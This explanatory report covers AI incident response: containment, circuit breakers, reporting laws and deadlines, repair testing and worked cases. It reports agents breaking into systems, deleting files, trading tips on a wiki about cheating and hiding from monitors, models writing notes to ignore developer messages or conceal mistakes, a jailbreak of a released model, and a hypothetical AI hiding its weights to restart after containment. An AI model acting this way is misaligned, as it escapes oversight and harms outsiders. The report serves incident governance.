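This advice suits an intruder who has been in a network for weeks and can be watched for another day. AI agents can act too quickly for it to work as well, and one has deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. The advice doesn't apply to failures like those of GPT-4o and Grok, where there was no attacker to keep the response secret from. Google also makes an exception for an imminent and clearly identifiable risk, when it may be right to turn a system off even though the attacker will know.

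Where there is an attacker, the decision rule can account for this problem by adding to C the value of what responders would have learned. Responders should be honest about who bears the risk while they learn. A company that watches a thief inside its own network mostly risks its own data, although customers' data may be there too. A developer that lets a fraudster keep using its model to study the method is risking the savings of the fraudster's victims.

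With AI agents, responders sometimes have a third option. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest switching a suspect agent to a simulated mode, in which it keeps proposing actions but none take effect. Responders could then watch what an attacker is trying to make the agent do without letting the harm continue. This would stop working once the attacker noticed that the actions had no effect, for example by checking whether stolen money had arrived.

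### Circuit breakers and systems that resist

Google fixes outages at once because "the system is not conscious of its actions and won't resist being fixed". That assumption is safe for a web server but may not hold for a capable AI agent, which could in principle treat containment as an obstacle to its task.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a response plan around this difference. The plan addresses extreme cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. He divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, as when trading programs set off a market crash. Separating the systems ends the problem. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to contain it.

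For accidental failures, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically when conditions pass a set limit and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically. A developer might use one to limit how many decisions an agent can make in an hour, or to stop the agent when it contacts an unexpected address.

For adversarial failures, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of escalating measures. People authorise each step, higher steps need higher authority, and each stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The lowest class includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and at most disrupts one data centre. Almost all of the nine actions in the table belong to this class. The next class cuts networks and denies computing power across a wider area. The highest shuts down critical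 infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He reserves it for threats worse than that near-certain catastrophe, and considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for it because a false alarm would be so destructive.

False alarms limit automation at a much smaller scale too. The monitor in the earlier example raised 1,009 alarms a day, nine of them real. If each alarm ended one conversation, about 1,000 users in a million would be interrupted needlessly, which a developer might accept. Withdrawing the model at each alarm would take the service down every 86 seconds. Automatic action therefore works best with the narrow, reversible measures at the top of the table.

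Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if the breaker fails. This is sensible for an agent in a test environment, but disconnecting a model that a hospital depends on may be more dangerous than leaving it connected. The hospital would need a backup before anyone installed such a breaker.

The main advantage of a circuit breaker is that it can act without anyone recognising an incident first. In the earlier chatbot example, a breaker that acted at the moment of detection would have cut the bad answers from 80,000 to 50,000. The remaining 50,000 would all have come from the five hours before detection, which the breaker would not have affected. An automated external defibrillator has the same limit, since somebody still has to notice the collapse and fetch it.

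Automated containment still depends on someone recognizing the problem, but they have to do it in advance. An engineer sets the limit that triggers the breaker, and can do so only for failures that someone has imagined. A breaker that trips on unexpected internet access would have stopped Anthropic's agents during their tests, but it would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which looked like success on the measures OpenAI was using.

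Accidental and adversarial failures are also hard to tell apart on the first day. Anthropic, for example, found incidents in July but did not conclude until September that its models had been reckless in them. Recklessness falls short of deliberate resistance, which would probably be harder to establish. Responders who had to classify a failure before choosing a plan could lose weeks.

Responders can avoid most of the delay caused by diagnosing an incident first if they let the circuit breaker act whatever the cause, and treat the system as adversarial until there is good evidence that it is not. In practice, this means the breaker does not reset automatically. Every harmless accident then causes a longer interruption, so the policy makes more sense for an agent with access to other people's networks than for a chatbot that has started giving bad recipes.

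Escalation has the opposite weakness, since someone with enough authority must approve each step. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and that people may not quickly become confident enough to take the most drastic steps. No one has tested his proposed framework in a real emergency of the kind he describes. Any developer could take the lower steps now, and the easiest way to prepare is to decide in advance who may order each one and who may do so if that person cannot be reached.

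## Warning those who can act and reporting to regulators

A developer can contain a failure only on systems it controls. If an agent has entered another company's network or altered its records, the people who run that network have to complete the containment, and they cannot start until someone tells them. Incident plans tend to group this warning under "notification" with reports to regulators and statements to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a single step for external reporting, in which staff check whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is advisable. But victims, regulators and newspaper readers can do very different things with the same news, so the consequences of telling them late are also very different.

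### What each recipient can do with the news

Suppose an agent leaks login keys belonging to 40 companies, and a thief uses them to break into two companies an hour. If the developer warns all 40 after one hour and they change their keys at once, 38 escape. If the warning comes after eight hours, 24 escape, and after 20 hours, none do. Shutting down the agent, even in the first minute, would not help, because the thief would already have the keys.

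A regulator usually cannot change anyone's keys. It can investigate, demand a repair or impose a fine, and a few days' delay makes little difference to any of these. Public disclosure helps researchers, customers and other developers learn from the failure, even a month later. In the first hour, it could do harm by telling other thieves that the keys exist.

Warning those who can act should happen alongside containment, much as the emergency call comes at the start of the chain of survival. One engineer can stop the agent while a colleague writes to the victims. The regulatory report and the public account can come later, like the record of a cardiac arrest that goes to a registry such as CARES after the emergency.

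A warning can be short, because the recipient only needs to know which systems are affected, since when, what to do now and whom to call. The sender can explain the cause later and doesn't have to be certain before sending the warning. If it costs a company $500 to check its logs and a break-in would cost it $100,000, a warning is worth sending whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. The main limit is trust, because a company that has checked its logs five times and found nothing may ignore the sixth warning.

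Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider immediately, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*. This duty is separate from any report to an authority. It covers cases where the deployer finds a problem that it cannot fix but the provider can.

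The same distinction helps in judging late disclosures. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. The delay kept other developers from learning about the failure. It may also have left the victims exposed, depending on when Google told them. In the Philadelphia false-tip case, the message to the police was itself a warning, and it came 81 days late.

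### When a report or publication cannot wait

Some regulators can help prevent further harm as well as investigate. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If a triage system fails in one hospital, an authority may know which other hospitals use it, or be able to order them to stop using it. A report to that authority also serves as a warning, so it should go out as fast as any other warning. The same applies to reports to a police force or public safety agency that can protect people in danger.

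Sometimes the government is the victim and needs a warning for the same reason a company would. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI sent its late notice to Australia about the breached Medicare portal to a general public inbox, which risked further delay before officials could check the portal and close the gap. Developers can avoid this by collecting emergency contacts in advance, at least for large deployers and government security teams.

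A public notice becomes urgent when the developer cannot identify who is at risk. If a chatbot has been recommending wrong doses to people who use it without an account, a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

Software security researchers have long faced this choice. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the company that can fix it and waits before publishing, since early publication would help attackers. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gives the affected company 90 days to release a fix. The team then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. If attackers are already using the flaw against users, the wait is seven days. Secrecy protects people less once attackers know about the flaw, and users who hear about it can at least switch off the faulty program.

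These waiting periods are getting shorter. Project Zero plans to cut its 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduced the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because AI is now used to find flaws. If AI helps attackers find the same flaw sooner, each day of private notice gives less protection.

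Outsiders who find faults in AI models can follow a similar rule. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is reasonably likely to reduce harm. It applies the norms of software security mainly to flaws that attackers could exploit soon and that have a feasible technical fix, and it treats most undesirable model behaviour as a separate category. This fits the test used here, because private notice is most useful when the recipient can use the extra time.

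### The reporting laws

By July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since followed, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out of a test.

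The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The only time limit in the article itself is "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

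The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets time limits for an initial incident report and asks for fuller reports later. The limits run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The most severe incidents have a limit of two days, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) gives the limits as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The limit for a death is ten days.

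Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which turns on results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
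- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report an incident once it knows of the incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The blog post *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* lists the deadlines as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for the most serious cases. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The European Commission expected these reporting rules (Article 73) to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

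California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also allows a developer to amend its report as it learns more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the duty applies to large developers, but the statute does not limit it to them.

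Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the fourth, which doesn't require actual harm, as a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

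New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. Both target large frontier developers.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | What starts the clock | Time limit | Partial first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious harm and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes |
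| EU Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm | Awareness and a likely causal link | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes, the developer may amend it |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | Taken here as discovery | 72 hours | Hard to avoid in 72 hours |
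| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | Taken here as discovery | 72 hours | Hard to avoid in 72 hours |

These deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August. Under a 15-day rule, a report at the end of August, about seven months after the break-in, could have been on time. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the delay came before detection.

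### The deadlines applied to one incident

Suppose a company makes a frontier model and sells hospitals in Europe and the United States a triage system that runs on it. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, staff recognise that the system's agent has escaped their control, broken into hospital pharmacy systems and changed drug orders. Two patients have been seriously injured, and others are in danger because the altered orders are still in the hospitals' records. The company has signed the EU code. For comparison, suppose it has also adopted the voluntary framework that OpenAI published in September 2026.

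The table assumes that awareness, discovery and a likely causal link all come at 09:00. Limits in days start counting on Tuesday.

| Notice | Limit | Latest time or date |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the hospitals | As soon as possible | Monday 1 March, within minutes |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | 09:00, Tuesday 2 March |
| New York | 72 hours | 09:00, Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 09:00, Thursday 4 March |
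| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| OpenAI's framework, case ready for disclosure | 6 business days | Tuesday 9 March |
| California, ordinary report | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| EU code, serious harm to health | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| Article 73, if it already applied | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| OpenAI's framework, minor investigation | 12 business days | Wednesday 17 March |

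If a patient had died, the report would be due by Thursday 11 March under the ten-day limits in both the EU code and Article 73. If the case were grave enough for their two-day limits, the report would be due by Wednesday 3 March. The EU's data protection law may require a separate notice if the agent exposed patients' records.

Suppose the altered orders injure another patient every six hours until the hospitals correct them. Four more patients would be injured by the time California's 24-hour deadline passed, 12 by the 72-hour deadlines and 60 by the 15-day ones. Shutting down the agent at 09:01 would prevent new false orders but not correct the old ones. The company could therefore meet every legal deadline and still leave patients in danger, unless one of the authorities warned the hospitals.

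California's 24-hour rule comes closest to requiring a useful warning, because the report goes to someone who may be able to protect people. But a day is a long time to wait when a phone call to a hospital pharmacy could prevent the next injury.

### The wiki incident

The real case that prompted OpenAI's framework involved no injuries. In 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents on a set of tasks, the agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a private message board for roughly two months. They left one another tips on how to cheat, hack and hide their behaviour from human monitors.

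Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective published the evidence. Nolan reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, while The Next Web reports roughly 18,000 posts. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

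The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. That evidence was circumstantial, but on 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own but did not give the date it found out. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

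After the breach at Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress.

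In its defence, OpenAI said the two cases were different in kind. It handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, with the usual response procedure, because its models had compromised another company's systems. It considered the wiki case an example of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and similar to examples it had already published. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a company statement that it was "past time for us to define standards".

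The distinction is reasonable for deciding which team investigates, but much less useful for deciding whom to tell, because misalignment can affect outsiders without a security breach. The wiki's moderators were deleting pages while agents worked around them. A short message from OpenAI, with a list of the accounts and a promise to stop the agents, would have saved them work however the company had classified the incident. Other developers, if told, could also have searched for the same behaviour in their own tests.

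### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. They place it on one of three tracks:

- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
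- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

The two targets presumably run from the day the teams place a case on a track, so they would not limit the time before an employee flags the case or the time the review takes. The example above gives the earliest possible dates, since it assumes the company recognises, reviews and classifies the incident on the same Monday. If the review took two weeks, the six-day target would end on 23 March instead of 9 March.

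When a case involves third parties, somebody else may need to act. The slowest track suits a public account of such a case, because a hasty one could expose a victim's weaknesses, but the victim should hear sooner. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

The first six reports show the kind of behaviour the framework covers. An unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family wrote notes telling its future self to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes about concealing its mistakes. Another model invented earnings data after trying to use login keys it had found exposed on the internet. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites or used an internal software store as a message board.

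OpenAI describes the six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, although the earliest example dates from October 2025. This suggests some of the behaviour went unnoticed for months, and a target in business days does not address that delay. The reports are still useful. None of the behaviour appears to have caused serious harm, so most of it would probably have gone unpublished under the laws on serious incidents.

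Critics object that OpenAI decides what qualifies. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still conceal a case. OpenAI itself called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that expanding the law would be a more durable solution because it would apply to every company.

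OpenAI says that the framework favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, and that an employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This should help when a cautious manager blocks a routine report. It would have helped less with the wiki, if the employees who spoke to Reuters were right that executives wanted silence. An outside reviewer with access to the rejected cases would be a stronger check, as would publishing how many cases employees flag and how many OpenAI discloses. Those counts would reveal little about any one case.

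### Incidents that the EU duty may miss

OpenAI had signed the EU code before the wiki incident, so its complaint that no standard existed is not entirely accurate. But The Next Web concludes that the incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. It was not obviously a cybersecurity breach, because anyone may edit the wiki, and it did no measurable serious harm.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the breach was reportable. It caused no death, injury, disruption to critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity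 breaches, but that guidance is not binding.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The outcome may clarify what a report must contain, but it may not settle whether a developer must report an agent that evades its controls for months and, by luck, harms nobody.

Any definition that depends on results has this weakness, because authorities cannot get early warning of a dangerous pattern if developers have to report only after somebody has been badly hurt. California's category for deceptive models partly avoids the problem because it doesn't require a victim, and agents that swap advice on hiding from monitors at least come close to fitting it. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to comply with the California law,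 defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in any of the three state laws.

A broader duty to report every odd action by a model would give regulators too many false alarms, the same problem that reviewers of an automated monitor face. A better rule might require a report when a model takes an unauthorised action outside the developer's own systems, whether or not it does harm. That would cover both the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, but not a model that only writes strange notes during training. Some of those notes are worth knowing about, so voluntary publication would still be useful.

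### The case against early reports

Early reports are often wrong. Anthropic changed its first explanation of its July incidents in less than six weeks, after further experiments. A regulator that acts on a mistaken report may require the wrong fix, and a public correction seldom reaches everyone who read the original report.

Reports also take time when responders have little of it. In the hospital example, the company has to deal with authorities in three states and the EU during the first week, while only a few engineers know what the agent did. But the time needed depends on what a report must include. California asks for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Someone other than the lead engineer could write that in an hour. California may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least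 as strict, which would reduce duplication if Congress passed one.

Legal exposure is harder to dismiss, because a company that describes its failure in writing may help the people who later sue it. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and The Next Web mentions a reported investigation by California's attorney general. A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer waiting for a finished investigation over releasing a hurried page of facts.

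Lawmakers have tried to reduce this risk. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. However, California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may still pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Even if a report admits no wrongdoing, a lawyer can use the facts in it to decide where to look for evidence.

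Staged reporting addresses most of the objection that early reports may contain errors. In the first report, responders state what they already know, such as when they found the failure, which systems it reached and what they have switched off. They leave the cause for a later report, after they have had time to investigate.

The rules differ in how firmly they require a follow-up report. Article 73 provides for a complete report to follow an incomplete one. In California, a developer "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, so a company could send four brief answers within 15 days and never tell the state what caused the failure.

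## Repair, investigation and return to service

Investigating an AI failure can take weeks. After containment, the faulty system is off and the harm has stopped, so engineers can look for the cause without much hurry. Responders have more urgent work. They have to help people still in danger immediately, and remove whatever could restart the harm before they switch the system on again.

### What to finish before lifting containment

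The order in this table is a proposal, and the later rows can wait only while containment holds.

| Task | When | Risk of leaving it late |
|---|---|---|
| Help people still in danger | At once, during containment | Injuries continue after the system is off |
| Revoke leftover access | Before lifting containment | An agent or intruder gets back in |
| Delete or isolate faulty copies | Before lifting containment | The fault keeps running somewhere else |
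| Correct or isolate corrupted data | Before any system uses the data again | A repaired system repeats old errors |
| Block or repair the fault and test the result | Before lifting containment | The same failure happens again |
| Find the root cause | Within weeks | A related fault goes unnoticed |
| Retrain the model, if necessary | Within weeks or months | Users depend on a stopgap for longer |
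| Pay compensation | Within weeks, or sooner for people who cannot cover their losses | Victims carry the cost |
| Publish a full account | Within weeks | Other developers repeat the mistake |

An agent that has entered another company's network may have copied login keys, opened accounts or scheduled tasks to run later. All of these remain after the agent is shut down. Responders should replace every key the agent could read, because replacing a key usually takes minutes and proving that nobody copied it may be impossible.

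Faulty copies are easy to overlook because one model can run in many places. A deployer may have tied its product to a particular version so that updates don't change its behavior, and could keep using the faulty version after the developer has moved everyone else off it. An agent's saved notes can also pass a fault on to the repaired model. One of the models in OpenAI's September reports wrote notes telling its future self to ignore developer messages, and a repaired model that read them might obey.

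In the hospital example, the agent had changed drug orders. If the company repaired the agent and restarted it on the same records, it would work from false orders and might copy them into other systems. Staff can set aside the records the agent touched and let the system use the rest, without having to correct every record first.

Before returning a system to service, a developer needs good evidence that the harm will not recur. It may get this by going back to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or by leaving a risky feature off, as Anthropic did when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations. One could reasonably object that nobody can trust a repair without knowing what caused the failure, but a developer that insisted on a complete explanation might never restore some systems. The search for a cause can be slow and may never produce a clear answer. Anthropic was still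 analysing its July incidents on 31 August, a month after first reporting them.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority allowed ChatGPT to return while its investigation continued. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and resumed the service that spring.

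### Removing the threat first

Containment can make a threat harmless without removing it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment at that point "resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. If the failure was growing, those conditions are much worse than at the start. In the earlier example, harm began at 1,000 events an hour and doubled every two hours. If responders contained it after eight hours and then lifted containment with nothing else changed, the harm would resume at 16,000 events an hour.

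In an accidental failure, removing the threat may only require disabling the mechanism through which several systems were triggering one another. An AI system that resists control could be much harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that containment is easing, it restarts the system, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. This scenario is hypothetical and would require great hacking skill. The more ordinary danger is that the system restarts by default when someone restores the power or the network.

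He therefore recommends restarting in a safe mode, with only enough capability to run diagnostics, until responders have verified that the threat is gone. The surest remedy he considers is to leave some containment in place indefinitely or to replace the infrastructure altogether. He doubts that anyone would do this on a national scale unless the damage had been close to existential. On a smaller scale, engineers routinely erase a single server and rebuild it from a clean copy.

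A similar relapse can happen after cardiac arrest, because a shock may restart the heart without clearing the blocked artery that stopped it. Doctors have to accept this risk because the patient needs blood circulating to survive while they treat the artery. AI responders can usually keep the system off until they have dealt with the cause of the danger, so they have less excuse for a relapse.

### Repairing a model

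Suppose a health chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose of a medicine for a child. The engineers first try to reproduce the failure by repeatedly rerunning the conversations in which it happened, with the same model, system prompt and retrieved documents. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the failure rate is 2%, and they can measure a repair against it. If none are wrong, the rerun may not match the original conditions, for example because a document has since changed.

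Next the engineers narrow down the cause by changing one component at a time. If the rate stays near 2% with last month's system prompt but falls sharply with last month's medicine leaflets, the current leaflets are the likely cause. Sometimes the fault comes from a combination, as OpenAI concluded about GPT-4o, and no single change makes a difference. The engineers then have to test components together, which takes longer.

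What they have learned about the cause guides the choice of repair:

- A filter suits a narrow fault that someone can describe precisely. The fault remains in the model, though, and the filter may block harmless requests.
- A configuration change suits a fault in the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the permissions of a tool.
- Retraining suits behaviour that comes from the model itself and appears in too many forms for a filter to catch. It is the slowest choice, and the new version may have faults that the old one lacked.

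A developer can combine filtering and retraining. It might return a model to service behind a filter and retrain it over the following month, as long as someone is responsible for completing the retraining.

### How many trials a fix needs

Because a model's answers vary, the evidence for a fix is a low failure rate over many trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

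(1 − p)^n

A model that still gives a wrong dose once in every 100 answers has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 trials without a failure. By convention, testers say that 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate still plausible is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Trials, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in 100,000 conversations |
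|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The health chatbot had a failure rate of 2% before the repair. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 300 clean trials would be about 0.2%, so that result would be strong evidence that the repair helped. It would be much weaker evidence that the repair eliminated the failure, since a rate of 1% would remain plausible.

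A test loses its value if the team repeats it until it passes. If the model's true failure rate is 0.5%, a batch of 300 trials has a 22% chance of showing no failures. A team that ran up to five batches and reported the first one without failures would have a 72% chance of reporting a pass without improving the model. The team should decide on the number of trials in advance and count every failure. With one failure in 300 trials, a true failure rate as high as about 1.6% is still plausible.

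Running one question 300 times tests only the answer to that question, so engineers need many phrasings, including some they did not use to develop the repair. They also need to check whether the repair has introduced new faults. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicine would pass the dosage test, but parents would lose a service that had mostly given them correct answers. The team should run ordinary questions through the old and new versions and compare how often each refuses or answers incorrectly.

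### Gradual release and conditions for stopping

Releasing the repaired model to a small share of users limits the harm from anything the tests missed. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a release to 1% of them exposes about 10,000 conversations on the first day.

The developer should decide before the release what result would stop it. Suppose the system handles 10,000 conversations on the first day, the developer can accept one failure in 10,000, and the limit for that day is five failures. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a needless stop is about 0.4%. If the rate is ten times as high, the chance of reaching the limit is 97%. This assumes that monitors catch every failure. If they miss many, the limit has to be lower. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the release without a meeting, and the previous safe version has to be ready to run.

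Gradual release is less useful for detecting rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about once every ten days in this trial, so a first week without one would be poor evidence that the model was safe. When one failure could kill someone, the developer has to rely more on targeted tests and on limits to what the model can do.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

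Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both from all customers that Friday. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

The withdrawal followed an order from the US government. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and did not detail the security concern. The order took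 effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. That may have slowed the repair, though Anthropic does not say whether it did. Containment tends to last longer when it locks out the people who understand the fault.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

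If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the public record contains no detailed case against it. By 12 June, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration's broader concern was misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

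The main technical change before the return was a new safety classifier. It blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic chose a filter over retraining. This was sensible for one known technique, but the classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

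The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic did not publish the number of trials. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes, or about 775 with three successes. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the information in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make these successes less worrying. The figure also applies only to the reported technique and does not measure how well the classifier handles new ones.

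On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, which came back first, had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its users were few and vetted. Their experience could help find ordinary faults, but it would reveal much less about how the public might misuse Fable 5, so it was no substitute for a gradual public release.

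Lutnick's department decided when the controls would end, while Anthropic designed the new classifier and relaunched the models. Sobhan reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

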